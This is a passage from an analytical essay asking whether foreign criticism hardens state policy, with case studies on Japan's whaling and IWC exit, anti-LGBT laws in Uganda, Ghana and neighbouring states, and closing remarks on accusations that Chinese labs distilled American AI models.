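Australia had taken Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. In March 2014 the court ruled that the Antarctic permits were not for scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan stopped the hunt for one season and resumed it the next year under a new programme (Human Wrongs Watch, *Japan to Hunt Whales Again Despite Wide-Spread Rejection*, 2018). It cut its target from about 850 minkes to 333 and promised to test methods that don't kill whales, such as taking skin samples. The fleet caught 333 in each of the next four seasons, more than the 251 it caught in the last season before the ruling.

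Japan obeyed the judgment, but in October 2015 it also told the UN that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction in disputes over marine life. This made it much harder for anyone to bring another such case.

### The vote in 2018 and the exit

Between 1990 and its exit, Japan asked the Commission 21 times to allow its coastal whalers a small catch, and the Commission never agreed. In 2014 Japan asked for 17 minke whales. In September 2018 it proposed a Sustainable Whaling Committee to recommend catch limits, and the Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. The Japanese delegation then said it would have to consider every option.

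The government announced on 26 December that it would leave the commission. The withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and Japan resumed commercial whaling the next day, but only in its own waters. Japan had considered leaving many times before, but the foreign ministry had argued for reforming the commission from within, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan risks isolating itself by quitting whaling commission*.

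Leaving the Commission was a more serious kind of defiance than an angry speech, because it freed Japan from the moratorium and its critics lost the annual or biennial meeting where they could make it defend its whaling. Japan still sends the Commission its catch data and provides the ship for a joint survey of North Pacific whales, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan's continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*. The United States, by comparison, has stopped giving the UN reports on its human rights record.

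### Did criticism harden Japan's policy?

The argument that shaming Japan backfired starts from the fact that hardly anyone there eats whale. Supplies of whale meat peaked at 233,000 tonnes in 1962, nearly two and a half kilograms a person, and had fallen to about 3,000 tonnes by 2023, or 24 grams a person. One would expect a government to give up such a small industry to please its allies. But in a 2019 poll that Kolmaš cites, 53 percent of Japanese people approved of leaving the Commission and only 37 percent were against it.

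Kolmaš attributes this largely to how foreigners campaigned. He distinguishes "soft" shaming, such as diplomatic notes and criticism within institutions, from "hard" shaming, such as protests in whaling towns and attacks on ships. He thinks soft shaming influenced Japan before the moratorium, and that the hard shaming that followed either had no effect or did harm. Pictures of foreigners attacking Japanese crews helped politicians present whaling as a struggle against Western cultural imperialism.

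The claim that whaling is central to Japanese culture became prominent only in the late 1980s, after the moratorium. Large-scale modern whaling in Japan began in the twentieth century, and the American occupation authorities encouraged it after 1945 as a source of cheap protein. The timing suggests that the cultural argument was partly an answer to foreign criticism. Burgess (2016), in *Killing the Practice of Whale Hunting*, argues that foreign pressure is counterproductive because whaling has become a mark of being Japanese. Hayashi used the cultural argument in 2013 when he called the criticism a "cultural attack".

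This kind of resentment was useful to politicians. Toshihiro Nikai, then secretary general of the ruling party, asked why some countries complained about another's food, and said of the Commission's members that "they never listened to us". Common Dreams (2024) quotes him and notes that his constituency included the whaling town of Taiji.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. A single poll taken after the decision can't show that foreign campaigns raised support for whaling. Kolmaš reports a growing tendency to support whaling after the campaigns, but gives no earlier figures. A better test would compare polls from before and after Sea Shepherd's first voyages. Ideally, the polls would include a question about another dispute with foreigners, to check whether people were just becoming more nationalistic in general.

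The contrast between soft and hard shaming is also doubtful. Japan's one big concession came when the United States threatened its fishing quota, and that threat was neither soft nor really shaming. Sea Shepherd's attacks, such as throwing acid at a ship, aren't shaming either, as most people use the word. Japanese voters might have resented those attacks while caring very little about a resolution criticizing Japan.

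Kolmaš's argument about public opinion is also in tension with his description of the Japanese state. He describes it as insulated from society and forming norms from the top down, with reporters' clubs that pass on the government's view. If so, the government itself may have created most of the public's support for whaling. That support could have made leaving easier, as he says, but it is unlikely to have forced the decision.

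### Other reasons to keep whaling

Many people in Japan had reasons to defend whaling that didn't depend on foreign insults. *Save the whales, save the earth*, a thesis on the exit, attributes the decision to resentment of Western imperialism and an "Iron Triangle" of politicians, officials and businesses that make policy to suit one another. Whaling employs only about 1,000 people, but they live in a few coastal towns where they matter to the politicians who represent them. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's constituency included Shimonoseki, the home port of the whaling fleet.

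Officials also have a budget to protect. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *捕鯨対策*, a budget summary, puts spending on whaling at 5.07 billion yen for fiscal 2026, and the agency's request for 2027 is almost the same. The 2026 figure equals about 15.6 million yen for each whale caught in 2025, though some of the money pays for non-lethal surveys and for persuading people to eat whale.

The Fisheries Agency itself gives another reason: it fears that if the case for protecting whales spreads, other catches such as tuna will face the same danger. Japan would then be defending whaling to protect fish that it values far more. Some Japanese already saw the campaigns against whaling and other fishing as one. *Whale Tales* (International Affairs Review, 2010) describes a country that thought its whole diet was under attack, although only about 30 percent of people ate whale.

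Japan had also threatened to leave long before anyone tried to shame it. In the late 1950s, Japan and some other whaling countries announced that they would quit the Commission in a dispute over quotas, but they never did.

These interests explain why Japan went on whaling better than they explain why it left. Masayuki Komatsu, a former Japanese negotiator at the Commission, thought leaving was bad even for whalers. In the Tokyo Foundation's *Japan Ties Its Own Hands in Withdrawing from the IWC* (2019), he argues that Japan should have stayed in the treaty, kept its research hunts and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters anyway. A purely self-interested whaling lobby might have preferred this. But the officials kept their budget after the exit, and Nikai got the commercial whaling he wanted.

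An opinion article in the South China Morning Post suggests, more cynically, that the government left the commission so it could appeal to nationalist sentiment while winding down a subsidised industry. Seven years later the industry is still subsidised, so this explanation seems less likely now than it did at the time.

### Did whaling get worse?

Japan caught far fewer whales after the exit. The table uses the Commission's figures for 1986 and Japan's own for later years, and lists each Antarctic season under the year it began.

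| Period | Antarctic | North Pacific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, commercial | 1,941 | 828 | 2,769 |
| 2005, research (the peak) | 863 | 375 | 1,238 |
| 2018, research | 333 | 304 | 637 |
| 2020–2025, commercial, average per year | 0 | 304 | 304 |

Japan's North Pacific catch was almost the same after the exit as in the year before. Its catch fell to zero in the Antarctic, where Sea Shepherd had chased its whaling ships and Australia had sued over the hunt.

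What matters for backlash is how many whales Japan would otherwise have killed, and here there is an unusually good guide. The Antarctic research programme was due to run until 2027 at 333 whales a year, and the North Pacific one until 2028 at 304. If both had continued, Japan would have killed

*6 × (333 + 304) = 3,822*

whales between 2020 and 2025. It actually killed 1,821, so about 2,000 whales survived because Japan left the institution that was supposed to protect them. This assumes that the research programmes would have gone on as planned, which seems reasonable, since the fleet had met its Antarctic target every year.

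But the number of whales caught doesn't reflect their size, and Japan now hunts some larger ones. The agency lists a minke whale at 5 to 8 tonnes and a fin whale, which Japan added to its resumed commercial hunt in 2024, at 80 tonnes. Japan caught 60 fin whales in 2025. If they averaged more than about 58 tonnes, the total 2025 catch would outweigh the 2018 catch, based on the agency's weights for the other species. The sei whale catch, however, fell from 134 in 2018 to 35 in 2025.

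The anti-whaling countries could perhaps have achieved much the same result earlier. In 1997 the Commission's Irish chairman proposed that Japan phase out its Antarctic research hunt and resume whaling in its own waters. According to the Fisheries Agency, Australia, Britain and others refused to continue discussing this and a similar plan. The fleet killed 7,434 whales in the Antarctic between the 2000/01 season and Japan's exit. The opponents presumably worried that permitting any commercial whaling would encourage other countries to start, and nobody can say how many whales those countries would have killed.

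It is much harder to say what Japan would have done without any criticism. Whale meat supplies fell by 86 percent between 1962 and 1985, before the moratorium took effect. If they fell because people had lost interest, whaling might have died out on its own, and criticism may have kept it alive by making it a matter of pride. But whale stocks were also shrinking and the Commission was tightening its limits, so the fall doesn't prove that people wanted less. And the American threat of the 1980s ended a hunt of nearly 2,800 whales a year. Even if later campaigns prolonged the remaining hunt, outside pressure as a whole probably reduced Japanese whaling a great deal.

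Japan's exit clearly shows defiance but is a poor example of backlash. The best argument for backlash concerns Japanese public opinion. The idea that whaling is wrong never took hold in Japan, and shaming may have made it harder to spread.

### Whaling up to 2026

Japanese whaling has survived the country's exit from the commission, though Komatsu wrote in *Hard Truths About Commercial Whaling in Japan* (2019) that leaving might finish the industry. The first commercial limits, in July 2019, allowed 383 whales of three species, according to Yiallourides's *Understanding Japan's Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law*. Japan added fin whales in July 2024. For 2025 it raised the limit for sei whales from 25 to 56 and cut the limit for Bryde's whales from 187 to 154. The limits for 2026 total 437 whales, of which the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for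 2026* leaves 412 for whalers after allowing for whales that die in fishing nets.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan points out that each catch limit is below 1 percent of the estimated stock and follows a method that the Commission adopted. Mark Simmonds of the campaign group OceanCare objects that Japan sets its own quotas and no international body endorses them. Both statements are correct. Japan has foreign scientists review its calculations, but they can't stop it from whaling if they disagree with the results.

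Catches have stayed below the limits. In 2025 whalers caught 326 whales (88 minke, 143 Bryde's, 35 sei and 60 fin), according to the Government of Japan's *Japan's Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025*. Japan's 2026 fisheries white paper, in its chapter *水産業をめぐる国際情勢*, attributes the poor minke catch partly to fewer whales coming near the coast. The season produced about 1,530 tonnes of meat, short of the industry's target of 2,000, according to ORCA's *Japan's 2025 whaling season*.

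A new factory ship, the *Kangei Maru*, replaced the old one in 2024. It is 113 metres long and can store 450 tonnes of meat. In August 2026 it called at Hakata, in southern Japan, to encourage local people to eat more whale, according to Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026). The whaling company that had the ship built evidently expects to keep whaling for decades, but it still has to find customers for the meat.

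Police in Greenland arrested Paul Watson in July 2024 while he was on his way to intercept the Japanese whaling ship *Kangei Maru*. They acted on a Japanese warrant over a 2010 clash in the Antarctic. Denmark refused to extradite him and released him that December, after nearly five months in custody. Japan had already ended the Antarctic hunt he used to disrupt, so its continued pursuit of him suggests that the confrontations left much anger behind. But he was accused of a part in injuring a crew member, and most governments would pursue someone for that.

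Japan also has a new critic in China's People's Daily. In July 2026, the newspaper's *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (2026) called the hunt illegal and accused Japan of hypocrisy after the Japanese prime minister hosted a summit on the oceans. Yet Japan's Fisheries Agency, going by past votes, lists China among the Commission members that support sustainable whaling. The newspaper therefore seems more concerned with Japan than with whales, which makes its criticism easy for Japan to ignore.

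### Why tuna went differently

Epstein and Barclay (2013), in *Shaming to 'green'*, find that Australia shamed Japan over whales but deliberately spared it over tuna. They explain this by two ideas of what a responsible country does. Australia was a "preservationist" over whales, wanting them left alone, but a "conservationist" over tuna, accepting fishing as long as the stock lasts. They argue that material interests can't account for the difference, but those interests surely played some part, because Australia's southern bluefin tuna industry sells most of its fish to Japan.

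Japan has accepted strict limits on tuna. After southern bluefin stocks declined, the commission that manages them cut quotas sharply from 2007, when Japan's quota was 3,000 tonnes. As the fish recovered, Japan's quota rose to 6,245 tonnes by 2021 and 7,295 tonnes for 2024 to 2026, according to the white paper.

Japan gave way on another species, the Pacific bluefin tuna, after some public criticism, so that case does not show that Japan yields whenever nobody shames it. Greenpeace accused Japan, South Korea and the United States of trying to block even a recommendation for a recovery plan, and joined other groups in calling for a moratorium on fishing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Agreement Offers Brighter Future for Pacific Bluefin Tuna* (2017) reports that the stock had fallen to 2.6 percent of its natural size when those countries and others agreed on a long-term plan in 2017. The state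 of the stock was itself a strong reason to act.

The more important difference may be that Japan could expect to catch more tuna later if it caught less now. Fishermen complained about the quotas for years, but the Pacific bluefin stock passed its recovery target in 2021, and Japan's limit for large fish rose by half for 2025. *Catch of the day* (Lim, 2026) reports that Japan has since secured a further 25 percent increase.

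Whalers were not rewarded for stopping. Critics wanted them to stop permanently, however many whales there were, and the review promised for 1990 never led to a new catch limit. After more than 25 years without commercial whaling, Japan could not get permission to catch 17 minke whales off its own coast.

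## Western pressure and anti-LGBT laws

Japan risked little by leaving the whaling commission, but Uganda's government had much more to lose by defying its critics. Western donors pay for much of Uganda's health care, and several threatened to cut aid after a bill against homosexuality reached parliament in 2009. Uganda has passed two such laws since then, and some who fought them think the threats made things worse.

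Lalor's *Diplomacy, Conditionality and Transnational LGBTI Rights* distinguishes quiet diplomacy, public diplomacy and financial conditions. Financial conditions, usually called aid conditionality, make aid depend on how a government behaves. A donor can threaten to cut aid in a speech or privately to the president, and in Uganda, whether the threat was public or private seems to have mattered at least as much as the money.

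### Uganda from 2009 to 2026

Britain outlawed same-sex acts in colonial Uganda. Governments after independence kept the law but seldom used it before the 2000s. In October 2009 David Bahati, a first-term member of parliament, proposed a much broader law. His bill prescribed life imprisonment for homosexuality and, at first, death for "aggravated" cases such as repeat offences. It also set penalties for promoting homosexuality or failing to report it.

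| Date | What happened in Uganda | When foreign pressure came |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Bahati introduces his bill | After: donors threaten aid cuts within weeks |
| Early 2010 | President Museveni opposes the bill | Before |
| Late 2012 | The speaker of parliament promises to pass it | Before: Canada's foreign minister had just criticised Uganda |
| December 2013 | Parliament passes it | Mostly after |
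| February 2014 | Museveni signs it | Before |
| August 2014 | The Constitutional Court annuls it | Before: donors had cut aid and lobbied in private |
| March 2023 | Parliament passes a new bill | Mostly after |
| May 2023 | Museveni signs an amended version | Before |
| April 2024 | The court strikes out some clauses and keeps the rest | Before: the World Bank had halted new loans in August 2023 |
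| February 2026 | Police arrest two women accused of kissing | The World Bank had resumed lending in June 2025 |

Western criticism of Uganda's two anti-LGBT bills can't explain why anyone wrote them. No donor had threatened Uganda over Bahati's bill when he introduced it, and in 2023 Western governments mostly spoke up after parliament's first vote. The criticism could still have affected what happened to the bills afterward, but it came before the annulment and the amendments as well as the two signatures, so the timing doesn't show whether it helped or hindered the bills.

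### How threats may have helped the bill

*Foreign aid donors, domestic actors, and human rights violations* (Dasandi 2022) draws on about 30 interviews with donor officials, Ugandan activists, government officials and others, most of them conducted in Kampala in 2017. Dasandi argues that Museveni had to satisfy both donors and Ugandans, and that public threats made this harder.

At first the threats worked as donors intended. Sweden announced in December 2009 that it would withdraw its $50 million in annual aid if the bill passed, and Museveni called the bill "fascist" and promised to reject it. But the bill was popular. Its supporters publicised the threats, and the debate shifted from a minority to whether foreigners could dictate Uganda's laws. People demonstrated for the bill in Kampala. Members of parliament feared that churches in their constituencies would turn on them, and according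 to one of Museveni's advisers, members from his own party told him they needed the bill to get re-elected.

In October 2011 the British prime minister, David Cameron, threatened to withhold some aid from governments that mistreated gay people. African activists published a statement against such threats that same month. They argued that aid sanctions would divide gay people from the rest of civil society, make their rights look more important than everyone else's, and support the idea that homosexuality was a Western import.

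Dasandi's best example of foreign criticism acting as a catalyst is from 2012. John Baird, Canada's foreign minister, criticised Uganda at a meeting of parliamentarians in Québec. An activist had warned him in 2011 about speaking out at the wrong time. Rebecca Kadaga, the speaker of Uganda's parliament, replied that her country was not a colony. She returned to a heroine's welcome at the airport and promised to pass the Anti-Homosexuality Bill as a Christmas gift to Ugandans. Dasandi's interviewees all agreed that the clash revived the bill, which had been getting little attention in Uganda.

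This is good evidence that criticism can affect timing, but weaker evidence that the bill would not have become law without Baird. The interviewees also thought that the bill's supporters might have found another opportunity. Parliament had not voted on the bill by Christmas 2012, shelved it again in 2013, and passed it that December, 14 months after Québec.

The argument that Western pressure led Museveni to sign the bill is weaker still. Andrew Mwenda, a Ugandan editor who opposed the bill, wrote that President Obama had boxed Museveni in by publicly warning him not to sign. But the ruling party had announced on 14 February 2014 that Museveni would sign, two days before Obama's warning. The warning at first led Museveni to put the law on hold for a few days, and he signed it on 24 February. Museveni may well have felt after the warning that he couldn't back down, and he said at the signing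 that he was asserting Uganda's sovereignty, but he would probably have said something similar without it.

Western threats can't have done much to turn Ugandans against homosexuality, because almost all of them were against it already. The Pew Research Center found that 3 percent of Ugandans in 2007 and 4 percent in 2013 thought society should accept it. The threats could have made people care more about the bill, but such polls don't measure that. Dasandi relies instead on what participants remembered three to eight years later. Many of the donor officials in Kampala had favoured private talks at the time, so they had some reason to remember the public statements as a mistake.

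### Laws that stop a norm before it arrives

Fernando Nuñez-Mietz and Lucrecia García Iommi argued in 2017 that Uganda was trying to block gay rights before they could take hold. *Mobilizing Against Human Rights* (2023) calls this "norm immunization." A government sees a norm spreading abroad and passes laws that prevent anyone from campaigning for it at home.

The content of Uganda's laws fits this explanation well. Same-sex acts were already illegal, so banning them again added little, but the ban on promoting homosexuality was new and aimed at campaigners. A 2026 publication from CMI, a Norwegian research institute, finds that this ban and other rules have effectively made LGBT activism a crime in Uganda, and that activists now work informally and out of sight.

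But immunization isn't quite the same as backlash against shaming, because a government can fear a norm that nobody has yet accused it of violating. In the 2000s, Ugandan activists were asking for equal rights and same-sex marriage was spreading in the West. Either might have alarmed Bahati without any pressure from donors. *Resisting human rights through securitization* (2019) applies the same idea to Russia and Hungary, and Russia at least had very little aid to lose.

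*Mobilizing Against Human Rights* adds the condition that politicians must portray the rights as a threat to the nation's identity. Foreign threats probably helped with that in Uganda, but they were only a small part of what Ugandans heard about gay rights abroad. *Transnational Backlash and the Deinstitutionalization of Liberal Norms* compares many countries and finds that exposure to global norms leads to both liberal LGBT policies and hostile ones. Ugandans would have heard about same-sex marriage even if donors had stopped making speeches.

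### Preachers, voters and Western money on the other side

The rival explanation starts with religion. Bahati wrote his bill shortly after an evangelical seminar in 2009, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and American evangelicals were influential in Uganda's movement against homosexuality. In 2023 an American group, Family Watch International, denied any direct part in the new law, but a commentary by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, cites sources who said the group had helped organise a conference and edit drafts.

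Western governments had also funded some of the law's supporters. *How foreign aid supported anti-LGBTQ+ advocates in Uganda* (Abrahams, 2023) reports that donors including the United States and Britain gave at least $40 million to organisations that campaigned against LGBT rights there. One British project listed the Inter-Religious Council of Uganda as a partner, although the council had already lost American funding over its anti-LGBT activities, according to Devex, a foreign aid news service.

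Most Ugandans seem not to have minded the American preachers' interference, presumably because they agreed with what the preachers said. This suggests that foreign pressure causes trouble mainly when it asks for something unpopular. It also makes the talk of sovereignty look partly like a convenient argument for a position that people already held.

Politicians also had their own reasons. Human Rights Watch (2025) describes how public figures used traditional and social media to spread misinformation about LGBT people before the 2023 law and build support for it. Sogunro (2025), in *Examining the Role and Influence of Local and Transnational Anti-LGBTIQ+ Actors*, studies Kenya, Uganda and Ghana, and finds that local and foreign campaigners together shaped laws that extended colonial restrictions. Ayoub and Stoeckl (2024), in *The double-helix entanglements of transnational advocacy*, draw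 on 240 interviews with officials and people on both sides of the issue to describe an international conservative movement that has copied many of the methods LGBT campaigners used to win recognition. Such a movement reacts to its rivals' successes, but it can start without a provocation like the Canadian minister's speech.

The 2023 law fits this explanation better than the one about donor threats. Brown (2023), in *Visibility or Impact?*, notes that Western governments did not protest prominently when Uganda's parliament passed harsher penalties for same-sex acts in 2021, or when Ghana's parliament received its own bill that year. Ugandan politicians revived the Anti-Homosexuality Act after this fairly quiet period.

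### Evidence that pressure held Uganda back

Bahati's bill took more than four years to become law despite its popularity, and Dasandi attributes much of the delay to foreign pressure. After their initial public threats, donors in Kampala agreed to raise the matter privately. A coalition of more than 40 Ugandan organisations advised them to stay quiet unless the bill gained momentum, in which case it would ask them to speak out. Donors also paid for much of the coalition's work.

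Donors kept up the pressure once the law was in force. They brought in an airline executive to tell members of parliament that bookings from Europe and North America had dropped, and persuaded the health minister to declare that everyone could get treatment. Opponents petitioned the Constitutional Court in March 2014. Such cases usually take years, but the court annulled the law on 1 August because too few members had been present for the vote. Museveni was due at Obama's summit of African leaders three days later.

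Dasandi thinks Museveni arranged this outcome to please both Ugandans and donors, by signing the law in front of the cameras and then letting the court strike it down. Museveni's public defiance in February was therefore a poor guide to what his government would do in August. LGBT Ugandans still had to live under the law for five months.

Donor officials believed that concerns about trade had persuaded Museveni more than concerns about aid. A Chinese firm cancelled plans for a garment factory because its main customer, a Western clothing company, feared a consumer boycott. Museveni wrote afterwards that Uganda should not give in to aid cuts, but that other peoples were sovereign too and could choose whom to trade with. Losing either a customer or a donor cost money, but he could yield to a customer without seeming to take orders. One official regretted that donors had not used the economic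 argument from the start.

In 2023 Museveni sent the new bill back to parliament before he signed it. The final version made clear that merely identifying as gay was not a crime, and it narrowed the duty to report people to the police. It kept the death penalty for "serial offenders" and up to 20 years in prison for promoting homosexuality, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. In April 2024 the Constitutional Court struck out several clauses. Steven Kabuye, a Ugandan activist, told Context that the ruling seemed meant to appease donors, who had objected that those clauses obstructed health care.

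The World Bank resumed lending in June 2025, with the Act still in force, after deciding that it had adequate safeguards against discrimination in its own projects. International IDEA thought the halt in lending had only strengthened the claim that LGBT rights were a form of imperialism. That may be so, but the halt came after the law and can't have caused it. Overall, pressure seems to have led to a long delay, one annulment and some narrower clauses, none of which Ugandan voters wanted, but it did not change the direction of Ugandan policy.

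### Ghana's unsigned bills

Ghana's parliament has passed two anti-LGBT bills, and by early November 2026 no president had signed either. The first passed in February 2024. The finance ministry warned that it could cost Ghana $3.8 billion in international aid (TimesLIVE, 2024). The money was World Bank funding spread over five or six years, or roughly $700 million a year. Ghana was recovering from a debt default at the time. President Nana Akufo-Addo said he would wait for the Supreme Court to hear challenges to the bill. The court dismissed them in December 2024, but he still didn't sign, and the bill lapsed when he left office the next month.

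Ghana's parliament passed the second bill on 29 May 2026. It carries up to three years in prison for identifying as LGBT and up to five for promoting or funding related activities (Africa Confidential, *Parliament’s anti-LGBTQ law risks $3.8bn in World Bank financing*, 2026). Within days the speaker told members to reconsider it because they had not followed the rules of procedure (allAfrica, *Ghana*, 2026). In July he called for the bill to return to the house because he was unhappy with its penalties. On 7 November the majority leader promised that a corrected version, with little change in substance, would reach President John Mahama that month (De Barros, *Ghana’s Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill*, 2026).

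The delays might just be due to careless drafting. The majority leader admitted that the bill had got some of its fines wrong, and the speaker, who twice asked for changes, is one of its strongest supporters. Party politics may be another reason. When Mahama's party was in opposition, it demanded that Akufo-Addo sign the first bill. Now Akufo-Addo's party is in opposition, and its leader in parliament has dared Mahama to sign that version without amendments (Ghanamma's *Sign The Same Bill You Shouted For In Opposition* (2026)). Each party has pushed hardest for a signature when the other was in government and would have had to find the money.

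The second bill may also be milder in places. Its leading sponsor complained in June that amendments would let some people and institutions advocate for LGBT rights without punishment, according to The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Anti-LGBTQ Bill Leaves Room For Advocacy* (2026). He wanted a stricter bill, so he may be exaggerating how much the amendments allow.

Africa Confidential reports that a finance ministry brief again puts the World Bank money at risk at $3.8 billion. This is the 2024 figure, so the brief may be old. The brief also mentions Ghana's $3 billion International Monetary Fund programme, which began in 2023 and was close to its end. The World Bank's return to Uganda also weakens the threat. If Mahama signs and the bank keeps lending, fear of losing this money will restrain the next government much less.

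Ghana is the best evidence that financial pressure can restrain a government without a public quarrel. The main warning came from Ghana's own finance ministry, which politicians there can't easily dismiss as a colonial power.

### Malawi, Tanzania and Nigeria

Foreign pressure freed two people in Malawi but may have harmed others. In 2010 a court sentenced Steven Monjeza and Tiwonge Chimbalanga to 14 years' hard labour after they held an engagement ceremony. Donors protested and threatened future aid, and President Bingu wa Mutharika pardoned the couple during a visit by the UN secretary-general. The next year Malawi outlawed sexual acts between women, which its law had not mentioned, and explicitly banned same-sex marriage. Brown calls this a backlash. The order of events fits that explanation, but it is hard to know whether parliament would have passed the changes anyway. In December 2015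 the justice minister dropped charges against two men and announced a moratorium on arrests, but a court suspended the moratorium a few weeks later.

In Tanzania, the governor of the Dar es Salaam region announced in 2018 that a task force would round up gay people. Donors condemned the plan, and some briefly suspended aid. Brown finds no clear benefit for LGBT Tanzanians, and says officials responded with more hostile rhetoric. However, the foreign ministry called the plan the governor's personal opinion, which looks like a partial retreat.

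Brown says Western countries provoked a backlash that made things worse in Uganda, Malawi and Tanzania, but he also calls Uganda a rare case in which foreign pressure helped to overturn a law. These claims could both be true if they refer to different years. He says Botswana, Angola and Mozambique decriminalised homosexuality because of local efforts, not foreign pressure.

Nigeria seems to be weak evidence for the catalyst theory. Its Senate passed a ban on same-sex marriage on 29 November 2011, a month after Cameron's threat, but the government had first proposed a ban in 2006. President Goodluck Jonathan signed the law in January 2014 without announcing it, and Nigerians learned of it several days later. If he had wanted credit for defying the West, he would probably have signed it in front of cameras, as Museveni did with Uganda's law the following month. Nigeria also had oil revenue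 and relied much less on aid than Uganda did, so donors had less leverage over it.

### What activists asked for

Ugandan activists' advice to donors has changed with the law. When parliament passed the first Act in December 2013, the coalition told donors to discuss aid cuts with the government only in private. It opposed the cuts because LGBT people might be blamed and other Ugandans would suffer. In April 2024, the activist Frank Mugisha called for further restrictions on donor funding, and Richard Lusimbo, who leads a group of health organisations, dismissed the partial court ruling as "window dressing" intended to restore funding (Devex).

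The change makes sense. In December 2013 Museveni had not yet signed the bill, and a public threat could make it harder for him to refuse to sign. By 2024 the law was in force, and its supporters had little left to gain from another quarrel. Activists may also have decided that private talks had failed.

Public threats have been much more common than actual cuts. The Netherlands, Norway, Denmark, the United States and the World Bank withdrew aid from Uganda in 2014, according to Public Health Post's *Uganda's Stonewall*. But Britain only reviewed where its money went, and many donors had already suspended direct support for the government's budget in 2012 because of a corruption scandal. American officials found that much of their money paid for HIV drugs, which half a million Ugandans were taking. One official from the US aid agency admitted there was "a lot more bluster to it than action".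 The threats therefore provoked a public quarrel with Uganda but put only some financial pressure on it.

Dasandi's interviewees thought that private pressure alone would have worked on Museveni, who was close to Western governments. This can't be checked, because every private conversation took place after the public threats of 2009, and Museveni knew that donors might carry them out. Governments that depend on voters may also need to say something in public. Donor officials admitted that domestic pressure largely explained why they cared so much about this law after saying little about the killing and torture of Museveni's opponents. Ugandans noticed the inconsistency, which made the threats look like a show for voters in donor countries. But without those voters, donors might not have pressed him privately either.

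A friendlier messenger may not solve the problem, although Terman's theory suggests it should help. *Value Similarity and Norm Change* (Lyon 2023) describes a survey experiment in Uganda that tested messages about same-sex rights from African and Western sources. Neither made people more accepting, and there were some signs of backlash. However, a single message is a weak test of what neighbours or local churches could achieve through years of work.

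### Harm to LGBT people

Sexual Minorities Uganda, a local campaign group, recorded 162 cases of persecution between 20 December 2013, when parliament passed the first Act, and 1 May 2014. It had recorded 19 in all of 2012 and 8 in 2013. Another Ugandan monitor, the Strategic Response Team, documented 306 violations of LGBT people's rights between January and August 2023. The monthly average was about 37 in the 2013–14 period and 38 in the 2023 period, though the two groups may have counted different things.

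Monitors probably look harder when a new law is in the news, so part of the rise may reflect increased reporting. But official statistics also miss many cases. Research presented at the LSE describes police arresting men who were seeking HIV tests at a clinic, subjecting them to forced anal examinations, and releasing them without charge, so a count of prosecutions would not include them. *Ugandans Wendy and Denise speak out after imprisonment for kissing* (Erasing 76 Crimes, 2026) reports that the two women whom police arrested in February 2026 spent nearly five months in prison and on bail. The authorities withdrew the charges in July (La Jiwe, *Ugandan authorities drop case against two women accused of kissing in public*, 2026), so the women won't appear in any count of convictions.

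None of these figures separates harm caused by the laws from harm caused by foreign threats. Activists told Dasandi that the threats increased hostility towards LGBT people. One could test this by comparing attacks in the weeks before and after Cameron's threat or the clash in Québec, because neither coincided with a vote in Uganda's parliament.

### Did the laws stop spreading when the pressure fell?

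Western pressure fell sharply in 2025. The Trump administration cut foreign aid and ended much American support for LGBT groups abroad, and the World Bank resumed lending to Uganda. If foreign pressure had been the main cause of anti-LGBT laws, those laws should have become rarer.

African states continued to pass anti-LGBT laws in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 Burkina Faso's military government made homosexuality a crime for the first time, punishable by two to five years in prison. Senegal, which already punished same-sex acts, toughened its law in 2026, and Ghana's parliament passed an anti-LGBT law that May. *Le Ghana adopte une loi anti-LGBT+* (Hessoun, 2026) presents Ghana's vote as part of a tightening of such laws across West Africa. Some of the outside criticism of Ghana came after the vote, such as the appeal to President Mahama in the International Commission of Jurists' *Ghana*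 (2026).

This is fairly strong evidence that such laws don't require new Western threats, but it doesn't show that the threats had been preventing them. Mali had criminalised homosexuality in late 2024, before the aid cuts, and both Mali and Burkina Faso had already broken with France and expelled its troops. Their rulers had little to fear from Western donors and many other reasons to look defiant. Resentment over earlier threats may also persist after the threats stop.

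The fall in aid has also caused harm. Mugisha told Context that the American cuts were making life more dangerous for LGBT Ugandans, and The Independent reports that HIV clinics in Uganda have closed. The United States has withdrawn much of its help but still has sanctions on some Ugandan officials over human rights violations.

The United States reduced its aid and its criticism together, so their effects are hard to separate. A donor that eased its pressure but kept giving aid would be a better test. The closest case is the World Bank's return to Uganda, where police were still arresting people under its anti-LGBT law eight months later.

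## When criticism of a state's AI conduct would harden it

Nobody seems to have measured whether foreign criticism of a state's conduct in the AI race makes that conduct worse. Conduct in the AI race means what a state does, or allows its companies to do, to lead in AI at the expense of safety or agreed limits. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports the nearest experiment on AI itself, a 2018 test of how Americans responded to messages about an arms race with China, none of which was a rebuke from a foreign government. Most of the messages changed little, but one produced a 27 percent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

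The best substitute for direct evidence is probably Gruffydd-Jones's COVID-19 experiment, since an epidemic, like an AI accident, endangers the criticized state's own citizens. In that experiment, American criticism increased support for the Chinese government among Chinese people who hadn't wanted to read it. Otherwise, one has to reason from criticism over human rights, whaling and anti-LGBT laws, and from a few exchanges in 2025 and 2026.

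### Accusations that Chinese developers copied American models

Distillation means training a smaller AI model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and isn't illegal, but the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to train competing systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of doing this illicitly. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that entities "principally based in China" were doing it deliberately and on an industrial scale. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry.

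American officials then tried a private approach. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne.

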